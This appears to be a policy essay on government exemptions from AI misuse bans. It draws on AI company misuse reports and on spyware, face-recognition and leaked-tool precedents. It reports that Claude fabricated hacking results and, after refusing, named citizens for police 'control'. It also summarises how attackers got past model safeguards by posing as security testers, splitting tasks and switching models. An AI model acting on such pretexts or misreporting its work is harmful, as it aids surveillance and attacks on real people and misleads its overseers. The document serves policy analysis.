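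One argument for worrying more about private attackers is that a pandemic makes a poor weapon for a government. Nobody can aim a disease that spreads from person to person, or stop it at a border, so it would soon reach the attacker's own soldiers and citizens. An army also wants to know when a weapon will stop working, especially if it plans to occupy the territory afterwards. History partly supports this argument, since several state programmes favoured anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, or botulinum toxin, which cannot.

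The argument doesn't hold for every government, since the Soviet Union prepared smallpox and plague as weapons. A state might vaccinate its own population first, or keep such a weapon as a last resort for a war it was already losing. A pathogen that affected only certain groups would also reduce the risk to the attacker's own side, though such pathogens remain speculative.

A state can also cause a pandemic by accident. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. The experiments would introduce mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between humans. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also lead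 to a laboratory accident. The plan was at an early stage, and Anthropic's filters confined the researcher to its weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help.

The argument is therefore persuasive about deliberate attacks by most governments, but not about accidents or theft. It also doesn't apply to people who want to kill indiscriminately. Aum's leader preached that the world was about to end, and a group that believes this has little reason to fear that a disease will spread back to it. Private attackers may account for a larger share of the risk of a deliberate pandemic than their share of past weapons programmes suggests, but nobody has the data to estimate how much larger.

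### Cyberattacks

Breach statistics cover far more incidents. The telecommunications company Verizon based its 2026 annual survey on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Positive Technologies' summary of the survey, *Verizon DBIR 2026*, reports that organised crime accounted for 87 per cent of outside attackers and state-affiliated groups for 15 per cent. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so the categories evidently overlap.

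A count of breaches gives a stolen customer list the same weight as a stolen missile design. It probably also understates spying, because a thief who wants a ransom has to announce the theft, while a spy tries to hide it. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) also notes that the data come from 2025, before the latest AI models.

The first widely known attack that AI carried out mostly on its own came from a state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which in September 2025 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for security firms and were testing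 defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting into a network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude sometimes invented results or reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its output.

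Within a year, private attackers were working in much the same way. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and data on about 200 customer organisations from another. One French-speaking activist went after 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. Anthropic concludes that it is no longer possible to tell who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is.

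Criminals may have been the first to use AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. In 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group for the first time identified an exploit of this kind that it believes was developed with AI. The user was a criminal who planned to attack many targets at once.

Some attackers are hard to classify as either state or private. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. Their software collected foreign military documents that matched the Chinese state's interests, and they scouted government networks abroad. But they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which governments don't usually ask of their hackers. They could be contractors, recruits in training or students building a portfolio.

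In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic researchers analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. The proportion they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse and did not report how many belonged to states, so the sample doesn't settle what share of the hacking states carried out.

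### Influence operations and fraud

Governments and private operators both use AI to produce propaganda. Of the nine influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, four had ties to governments or state media: two Russian, one Iranian and one from the United Arab Emirates. Two belonged to companies that sold influence to clients. Political operators or movements, including an Iranian opposition group in exile, ran the other three. The operations that could broadcast through state media reached the widest genuine audiences, while most of the others attracted little attention.

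A Turkish company came close to mass tailored persuasion. It used census data and millions of voter records to plan messages on race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It controlled about a thousand fake accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that its material spread among real communities.

A state runs the largest programme in these reports. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Their tactics included forging documents and impersonating US officials to frighten critics abroad. The user asked OpenAI's model to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead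 without the model's help.

A government can also buy such work from a private firm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one campaign to people who probably worked for a Chinese technology company serving provincial governments. They posed as Americans worried about data centres and electricity bills, and most of the posts got little or no response. *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that four of the ten cases in an earlier report probably came from China, but country of origin alone is weak evidence that the Chinese government directed them.

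Private operators who want money can do more direct damage with the same techniques. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on dating apps, and these talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The studio told customers that every profile was human and charged them to keep talking. OpenAI also found a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of Indonesians a month. Criminals probably cause the most financial loss, but governments would rank first in silencing critics.

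All these reports have a bias that affects any comparison of states with private people. AI companies can see only what happens on their own models, and Anthropic says that it publishes notable cases, not typical ones. The companies also define misuse by their own rules, so if a police force in a friendly country uses a model under a contract that permits surveillance, the company has no misuse to report, however badly the police treat the people they watch. The reports therefore contain much more about governments hostile to the United States than about the American and European agencies that most of the exemptions discussed so far would cover.

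### Selecting people for detention or attack

Anthropic's report describes several cases in which people working for or linked to a state used AI to single out members of the public. In one case from China, a user whom Anthropic links to a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the term officials there use for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive interviews and monitoring their movements.

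Anthropic could see the requests and the answers, so the existence of the guidance is well established, although no outsider has confirmed it. The company inferred the user's link to the police. Nobody has shown that an officer acted on the list or that any of the ten lost their freedom because of it.

In Mali, a consultant probably working for the state intelligence service used Claude to write the software for Lakana 360, a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, alert officers when somebody on a watch list enters an area, and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court order check removed from the part that writes dossiers.

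Anthropic saw the design work and says that the service had deployed the platform. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have separately documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. No published evidence shows that Lakana 360 selected any of those victims, so its link to these abuses is at most an allegation. The case does show how a conditional exemption can fail, because one contractor could switch off the condition in Mali's law through software.

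Older evidence from Xinjiang, in western China, connects selection to detention more directly. Leaked government documents that journalists published in 2019 describe a police data platform that flagged about 24,000 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. More than 15,000 of them were sent to what the government called education and training. China's government dismissed the documents as fabricated. Even if they are genuine, they don't show how much of the selection relied on AI and how much on simple rules, such as flagging everyone who had a certain app.

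AI's role in choosing whom to attack is more disputed. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers often approved strikes after only a brief check. The Israeli military acknowledged having a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, but denied using AI to identify terrorists.

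Private people can select victims too. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report worked alone, using AI to build a search engine from stolen data, including national health identifiers. The activist published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement. The activist could not arrest anyone, but could help a violent stranger find an address.

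### How much a ban with an exemption can prevent

A simple formula gives the most that such a ban can achieve. Let *s* be the share of expected harm that comes from actors whom the law exempts or cannot reach. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Let *c* be the fraction of the remaining harm that the ban stops. The ban then removes at most *c*(1 − *s*) of the total expected harm.

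The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| | AI-assisted fraud | Selecting dissidents for detention |
|---|---|---|
| Share from exempt or unreachable actors (*s*) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Fraction of the rest that the ban stops (*c*) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Most the ban can remove, *c*(1 − *s*) | 42 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Most it could remove with perfect enforcement (*c* = 1) | 70 per cent | 10 per cent |

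Better policing of private people would hardly help the dissidents, since even perfect enforcement would leave 90 per cent of the harm in place. Whether ending the exemption would help depends on who makes up *s*. If domestic agencies cause 70 per cent of the total harm and foreign ones 20 per cent, a rule that stopped half of the harm from domestic agencies would remove another 35 per cent of the total, almost six times as much as the original ban. If the shares were reversed, the same rule would remove only another 10 per cent of the total. In the fraud example, *s* might consist entirely of foreign gangs, in which case applying the ban to domestic agencies would prevent no further harm.

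The result is an upper limit because people adapt. A scammer who can no longer work in one country may move to another, and a private firm that loses its customers may start selling to an exempt agency. The formula also leaves out the good an agency might do with its exemption, such as finding a missing person.

### What the formula leaves out

Past records are a poor guide to *s* when most of the expected harm comes from rare catastrophes. No private group has caused a pandemic, but that doesn't rule out a substantial risk. Even if the chance of one were 6 per cent every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 50 years passing without one. A single pandemic could do more harm than all the smaller attacks on record combined, so a ban that stops few attacks might remove much of the expected harm or almost none of it.

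AI also changes each group's share of the harm by lowering the skill an attacker needs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports very different results for computer work and laboratory work. On a set of computer-based biological tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. According to another analysis in the review, such studies overstate the importance of hands-on skill. Newer models are also more capable than the ones in the trial.

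States also gain from AI. Chan and colleagues expect them to improve less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement may matter more when a government can combine it with specialist staff and automated laboratories. Experts at a 2025 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) thought that AI could enable more people to attempt an attack and make the most skilled people more capable. One expert noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had tested models from 2022. A value of *s* based on published trials may therefore be years out of date, and nobody can be sure whether the true value is now higher or lower.

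Finally, the formula assigns each harm to one actor, although several may have contributed to it. When criminals use a tool that leaked from an intelligence agency, the victim's loss counts as private harm, even though the exemption helped to cause it. Methods can also spread without theft. Anthropic says that by September 2026, every class of attacker it investigated was using the method it had described in November 2025, when it disclosed the Chinese campaign, and that free software now reproduces much of the same set-up. But criminals might have developed the method on their own rather than copied it from the state campaign.

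### Why a domestic ban misses foreign state groups

A country can outlaw attacks on its networks from abroad, but it usually cannot arrest the attackers. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none is known to have stood trial there. A government that ordered an attack is unlikely to hand over the people who carried it out, and its own law probably exempts them. If every country bans private hacking but exempts its own services, each country's law still allows those services to attack the other countries' citizens.

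Domestic law does reach the companies that supply the AI, so a legislature could require them to identify their customers and watch for attacks. This would make foreign operations slower and more expensive, but the cases so far suggest it would have limited success. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the people behind the data-centre campaign used virtual private networks to hide their location. After Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the chikungunya research, the operator of the platform was back within days, and later sent the questions that Claude had refused to answer to a more permissive model.

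Suppliers lose even this influence once a foreign agency runs its own model. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform, but the platform's AI runs on local computers, so the ban stopped further design work and left the finished system running.

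## What have earlier government-only technologies cost?

Governments have kept other intrusive or dangerous technologies largely to themselves, and some of these have a longer record than AI. Commercial spyware and Clearview's face database offer evidence of how officials use a tool that few others may use. Exemptions also assume that a capability in official hands will stay there, an assumption tested by leaked hacking tools and the 2001 anthrax letters.

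### Who bought Pegasus, and whom they watched

Pegasus is spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. It takes over a phone, sometimes without the owner doing anything, and lets the operator read messages and listen through the microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and it needs Israeli export licences. In most countries, a private person who hacks a stranger's phone commits a crime. The arrangement resembles an actor-based exemption administered by a company, since government agencies can buy the spyware but private people can't.

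Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or digital forensics tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. They classed 44 as autocracies and 30 as democracies. The count includes buyers of forensics tools, which extract data from phones the police already hold, so fewer than 74 governments may have bought spyware itself.

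Intelligence officials give higher figures. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. The head of US counterintelligence told Breaking Defense (2025) that nearly 100 had bought advanced phone spyware. In April 2026, the British centre estimated that about 100 countries had spyware or other intrusion tools that could work against British devices. These officials counted different things, so their figures don't show a trend.

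The best-known evidence about targets is a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected. Amnesty International and the journalists' group Forbidden Stories obtained the list, and Forbidden Stories' partners published their findings in 2021. They identified more than 1,000 people in over 50 countries, including 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and more than 600 politicians and officials. A number's presence on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone. The journalists also identified the owners of only a small fraction of the numbers, and a minister is easier to identify than a drug dealer with a prepaid phone. The list therefore shows that customers were interested in many people who were neither terrorists nor criminals, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all targets they made up.

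A document from a lawsuit by the messaging service WhatsApp names 1,223 people whom NSO's customers targeted through the app. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that 423 were in Mexico, 100 in India and 82 in Bahrain. A victim's location does not identify the attacker. For example, eleven of the people were in Syria, where Israel does not let NSO sell, so another country may have targeted them.

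Pegasus has probably helped catch serious criminals too. Mexican officials reportedly used it in the hunt for the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, and NSO says its customers have prevented terrorist attacks. Governments rarely release enough detail for outsiders to check such successes or weigh them against the abuses.

### The European Parliament's inquiry

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, in March 2022. The committee reported in *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023) that NSO had sold its products to 22 end-users in at least 14 member states, and that there had been illegitimate use in at least four countries: Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain.

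*Spyware*, the European Parliament committee's press release, describes how the four countries differed. The committee concluded that Poland's government had used Pegasus to watch its critics and stay in power, and that Hungary's had used spyware in a campaign against independent media. Both governments had dismantled independent oversight. Greece had "a fairly robust legal framework in principle", but later amendments had weakened it, and officials used spyware now and then for political or financial gain. Spain had independent courts and adequate safeguards, but in 47 cases the committee could not tell who had authorised the spyware.

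Each of the four governments had an exemption that was conditional by law, and the committee's findings are mostly about conditions that governments removed, weakened or ignored. Some governments refused even to discuss their use of spyware, citing national security. The committee replied that national security is not an unlimited exception to EU law, which is close to what the EU's highest court had held in *La Quadrature du Net*.

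The committee asked for limits on spyware rather than a total ban. Its chair, Jeroen Lenaers, said that controlled use could be an important tool against crimes such as terrorism. The members wanted police to use it only in exceptional cases, for a defined purpose and a limited time. They would have protected lawyers, doctors, politicians and journalists unless there was evidence of a crime. Governments would also have had to notify the targets and anyone else whose data the spyware collected. Popa (2026), in *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry*, found that most of the recommendations were still unanswered three years later.

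The inquiry was also spied on. *Espionage Against the European Parliament*, by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, reports that attackers repeatedly infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the committee, with Pegasus in October 2022 and March 2023. They could have read confidential documents and followed the committee's deliberations. Citizen Lab has not identified the attacker and has no indication that it was the Greek government. An email address linked to the attack also appeared in a campaign against journalists across Europe, which suggests that the attacker was a Pegasus customer with permission to operate in several countries. If that customer is a foreign agency, European voters cannot vote out the government behind it.

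### Poland's prosecutions

Poland has gone further than most countries in investigating its own officials. After the party that had bought Pegasus lost power in 2023, the new government opened investigations, and on 1 December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against nine people. The justice minister alleges that a former national prosecutor requested surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician, and received weekly reports that included conversations with clients. No court has yet ruled on the charges or allegations.

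*Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that elsewhere in Europe, spyware victims spend years in court while governments plead national security. Even in Poland, prosecutors made progress only after voters had removed the people under investigation from office, which is little help in a country where the governing party controls elections.

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleges that NSO "had full access" to what Polish agencies collected with its Pegasus spyware. NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond to the new allegation (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and monitors customers' systems. In 2025, Amnesty also found evidence that Intellexa, which makes the rival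 spyware Predator, could access its customers' systems remotely. If these claims are right, a tool that only governments may use can still expose its victims' data to a private company in another country.

### The spyware industry in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 the United States placed NSO on a trade blacklist, which makes it difficult for American companies to do business with it. Feldstein and Kot credit the measure with driving NSO to the brink of bankruptcy. But customers can change suppliers, as they did when two earlier market leaders, FinFisher and Hacking Team, declined. Google was tracking up to 40 companies that sell surveillance tools or software flaws to governments at the time of its study, described in Computer Weekly's *Dozens of surveillance companies are supplying spyware to governments, says Google*. The number of US investors in spyware companies also rose from 11 in 2023 to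 31 in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's count, reported in beSpacific's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* (2025).

WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO seemed a stronger deterrent. In May 2025, a US jury ordered NSO to pay more than $167 million, a verdict that Amnesty International called a "momentous win" in *Global* (2025). The judge later cut the sum to about $4 million but barred NSO from hacking WhatsApp. NSO has appealed against the ban, which could hurt it more than the damages because so many of its customers' targets use the app.

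NSO has meanwhile been trying to win over the US government. In late 2025 it announced that American investors had acquired it, and it appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and an ally of President Trump, as chairman. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that NSO has spent close to $8 million on US lobbying since 2020. In a court filing, NSO said it was "reasonably foreseeable" that a US law enforcement or intelligence agency would use Pegasus. The FBI had tried out the spyware in 2020 and 2021.

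Other customers never stopped using spyware. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identifies Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests, as a Pegasus victim in 2026. Starks's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026) reports that a Serbian digital rights group called the surveillance the country's biggest wave of spyware yet.

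US policy has also softened. In December 2025, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three senior figures associated with Intellexa. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them in connection with Predator abuses. In 2024, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel. The Biden administration paused the contract within days. Paragon's Graphite spyware was later found on the phones of journalists and activists in Italy. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025, and ICE closed it in January 2026. By then a US private equity firm had bought Paragon.

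ICE still uses spyware, but the government has not publicly said which product it uses or which people it has targeted. ICE's acting head confirmed in April 2026 that he had approved a tool for use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. When reporters asked in May whether agents still had Paragon's software, the Department of Homeland Security replied that it was "not going to confirm or deny" details, according to Wyoming Public Media (2026). By July, Senator Gary Peters, a senior Democrat, was demanding that ICE explain the purchase (CBS News, *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*).

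### The 2023 US order

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14093, issued in March 2023, is the main US limit on federal use of commercial spyware. It bars agencies from using a product that poses significant security or counterintelligence risks to the US government, or "significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or foreign person". The second test covers foreign use of the product against Americans or in human rights abuses.

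The test mainly concerns what other governments might do with the spyware. An American agency that read its critics' messages using a product with a good reputation abroad would violate other laws, but might still pass this test. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Paragon's sale to an American owner let ICE circumvent the order, and that the new ownership does not prevent officials from spying on personal enemies or spouses. The order does not exempt American vendors, but a US owner makes it easier to argue that the foreign risks are small.

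The agency that wants the spyware also judges whether it poses the risks described in the order. In its letter to Congress, ICE (2026) stated that the same official had approved the tool and certified that it did not pose those risks. ICE promised that any use would comply with the Constitution and involve its lawyers. It did not mention warrants, though the department later said that its methods abide by the Fourth Amendment.

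*Spy Games*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the order also does not address spyware the government makes for itself and does not mention state or local agencies. A county sheriff could therefore buy a product that the FBI may not use.

Even so, the order gave officials a reason to pause the Paragon contract for about ten months, which a voluntary promise might not have done. But the pause depended on an administration that wanted to enforce the order. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, could not establish whether anyone had completed the review before the contract resumed.

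### The Pall Mall code

France and the United Kingdom began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with spyware internationally. It led to a code of practice for states in April 2025. The first endorsements came from more than twenty governments, which accepted principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. In practice, this means having a legal basis for each use, limiting who may be targeted, controlling exports and helping victims. The code is voluntary, and no body can punish a government for ignoring it.

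Israel, where many of the leading vendors started, was not among the first to endorse the code. Feldstein and Kot found that 56 of the 74 governments in their data had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it, so a code without Israel leaves out the most important exporter. Supporters can reasonably answer that a common standard has to start with willing countries, and that buyers who follow it would change what vendors can profitably sell.

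Critics fear that the process will mostly help companies improve their image. NSO has cited it while describing its own export licensing as stringent. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told The Record that Israel had approved sales to authoritarian governments, including Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan, and that NSO had not published a list of the countries it had dropped because of abuse. The code would be more useful if governments had to publish such facts, since a vendor has a strong incentive to protect its customers.

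### Clearview after the settlement

Clearview's 2022 settlement ended most of its private sales but left its main market, government agencies, open. In 2023, its chief executive told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches and that the database had grown to 30 billion images, about ten times its size in 2020. In September 2025, ICE agreed to spend about $3.75 million on the software. The purchase covered child exploitation cases and assaults on officers, a broader use than the searches for missing people that Clearview's defenders often mention.

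The private ban did stop some intrusive uses. In 2020, the *New York Times* reported that John Catsimatidis, the billionaire owner of a grocery chain, had used Clearview to identify a man he saw with his daughter on a date. Today he would not get an account, but he could upload the photograph to PimEyes, a face search engine that sells subscriptions to the public. The settlement binds only Clearview, so it may have moved some private searches to a competitor.

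In a separate settlement, which a federal judge approved in 2025, Clearview gave the people whose faces it had collected a claim to 23 per cent of the company's value, a share then worth about $52 million, because it could not afford to compensate them all. They will receive more if Clearview sells more searches, which it sells mostly to governments.

### Wrongful arrests

In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid, who spent six days in jail. Detectives in Louisiana had searched Clearview for a man who was using stolen credit cards to buy handbags, and the software had returned Reid's face. Reid said he had never been to Louisiana. A detective's warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention the software.

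In 2026, local reporters in North Dakota described a more recent and worse case. Police in the Fargo area had linked Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, to a bank fraud after a face search, reportedly with Clearview. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. In several cases, officers had used other companies' software. They had also skipped basic checks, such as looking into an alibi or comparing the suspect's height and tattoos. The count is small beside a million searches, but it includes only the mistakes that came to light. Like Reid, many defendants do not learn that police used software to identify them, and some plead guilty to avoid a trial.

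The size of Clearview's database adds to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every ten million comparisons. If the wanted person is not in the database, a local collection of 100,000 mugshots would produce about one false match in every hundred searches, while a database of a billion people would produce about 100 in every search. The lookalikes from a very large database will also resemble the suspect more closely, so a witness who sees their photographs is more likely to confirm the mistake.

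### Has Clearview helped to solve crimes?

Clearview's facial recognition software has almost certainly helped police solve some crimes. In 2019, US investigators had a photograph from a child abuse case that showed an unknown man's face. The software found the same man in the background of an unrelated Instagram picture, which helped the investigators identify the abuser, who later went to prison. Police in Miami told the BBC that they used the software about 450 times a year and that it had helped them solve several murders.

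Clearview's facial recognition software has also helped clear an innocent man. Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide in Florida after a crash killed his friend. Conlyn insisted that the friend had been driving. A stranger had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat, but nobody had taken the stranger's name. Clearview gave Conlyn's lawyer access to the software, a search of police video identified the stranger, and prosecutors dropped the case. The company then offered the software to public defenders. Under the settlement, defendants with private lawyers have a weaker claim to access than those with public defenders, though the search would be equally useful to both groups.

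Measured benefits are harder to find. In a 2024 study of 268 US cities, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that police use of face recognition was associated with lower homicide rates. Their data ended in 2020 and covered many products, so the result may not apply to Clearview. In an earlier study, Johnson and other colleagues linked the technology to wider racial gaps in arrests. Few police departments publish how many searches led to a correct arrest, a wrong one or nothing. A conditional exemption could require them to keep such records, so that legislators would not have to rely on anecdotes from either side.

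### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered a serious flaw in Microsoft's Windows and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The agency reportedly used the tool for about five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. An intelligence agency may break into computers abroad, an act for which private people go to prison. A former NSA employee told the *Washington Post* that using EternalBlue was "like fishing with dynamite", so the secret was evidently very valuable for intelligence.

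The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, one of its hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools in 2016, and the public still does not know how it obtained them. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

On 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking files and demanding a ransom. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The US and British governments attributed the attack to North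 Korea.

NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, according to the US and British governments, but it spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and a White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue was not responsible for all of that damage, because NotPetya also spread through stolen passwords and another leaked NSA tool.

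The NSA's secrecy was only one cause of these losses. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many of the victims had not installed it. Someone else might also have found the flaw. But if the NSA had reported it, Microsoft could have fixed it years earlier, and more computers would have been safe by 2017.

An agency can also lose control of a tool by using it. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have observed an NSA attack and copied what it found, which more secure storage at the NSA would not have prevented.

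### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible, had developed anthrax vaccines for the US Army. The FBI put the damage at more than $1 billion, and cleaning the contaminated buildings alone cost an estimated $320 million.

The case against Ivins combined laboratory and circumstantial evidence. Geneticists found rare mutations in the anthrax from the letters and matched them to a flask in Ivins's care. He had also worked unusual hours at night shortly before the mailings. But more than 100 people had access to the flask or samples from it, and the FBI had to rule them out by other means. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder in the laboratory without anyone noticing.

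Two official reviews weakened the scientific part of the case. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found the laboratory evidence insufficient by itself. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Neither body concluded that Ivins was innocent. The FBI had also spent years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another former Army scientist, who received a settlement worth $5.8 million in 2008.

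The evidence linking the powder to a government programme is stronger than the evidence that Ivins was guilty. The letters contained the Ames strain, which researchers used mainly in defence work, including vaccine tests. The government responded by paying for much more of that work. The Government Accountability Office counted five US laboratories with the highest level of biological containment before the attacks and about fifteen by 2009. More people therefore learned to handle dangerous pathogens, which could improve the country's defences but also increase the number of insiders who might carry out an attack.

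### The Trenchant case

Contractors can leak capabilities as well. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years, he had taken at least eight sensitive components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, and prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

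The legitimacy tests in the managed access designs screen out strangers. Williams would have passed any of them, because he was in charge, had the right clearances and worked for an identifiable employer.

In 2018, Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO employee with stealing the company's code and trying to sell it for $50 million. Breaking Defense quotes the US counterintelligence chief's warning that phone spyware is increasingly available to criminal groups too, though much of that spyware comes from vendors who never limited their sales to governments.

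### Which costs came from the exemption?

Whether the exemption caused these costs depends on what would have happened under another rule. The answers below are judgements that assume each country would have obeyed its own law.

| Cost | If the ban had also covered the state | If the state had faced strict, enforced conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on journalists and opponents with Pegasus | Mostly avoided at home; foreign agencies could still attack | Much of it avoided, because few such targets would justify a warrant |
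| Wrongful arrests after Clearview searches | Avoided, but mistakes by human witnesses would remain | Many avoided, if police had to find independent evidence first |
| WannaCry and NotPetya | Less likely, though others could have found the flaw | Smaller, if the NSA had had to report the flaw sooner |
| Anthrax letters | Avoided only by a ban on defensive research as well | Less likely with closer checks on staff and stocks |
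| Trenchant's stolen tools | Avoided, since the firm would have had no lawful customers | Less likely with closer monitoring of senior staff |

The exemption is most clearly to blame for the domestic spyware abuses. Polish and Hungarian agencies could obtain Pegasus only because they were government bodies, and they used it to hack phones, which is a crime for everyone else. But even in these cases, a total ban would also have prevented some surveillance that was presumably of real criminals.

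The anthrax case is at the other extreme, because a rule that bound everyone equally would probably have left the same flask of anthrax in the same laboratory. A vaccine laboratory needs live anthrax whether it belongs to an army, a university or a company, and US law at the time allowed peaceful and protective research without reserving it for the state. The harm came from permitting the research at all, which a legislature may still think worthwhile because vaccines save lives.

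WannaCry falls in between. The NSA could lawfully build and use the tool because of its special position, but no general rule required a private researcher who found the same flaw to report it either. A rule that applied equally to the state and private people would have stopped the NSA from breaking into computers, which would have removed most of its reason for keeping the flaw secret, but nobody would have had to tell Microsoft.

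These precedents are an imperfect guide to AI. After Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue, the stolen tool worked only on computers without the update. Nobody can disable a stolen copy of an AI model this way, so a theft might do damage for longer, until defences improve or newer models make the stolen one obsolete.

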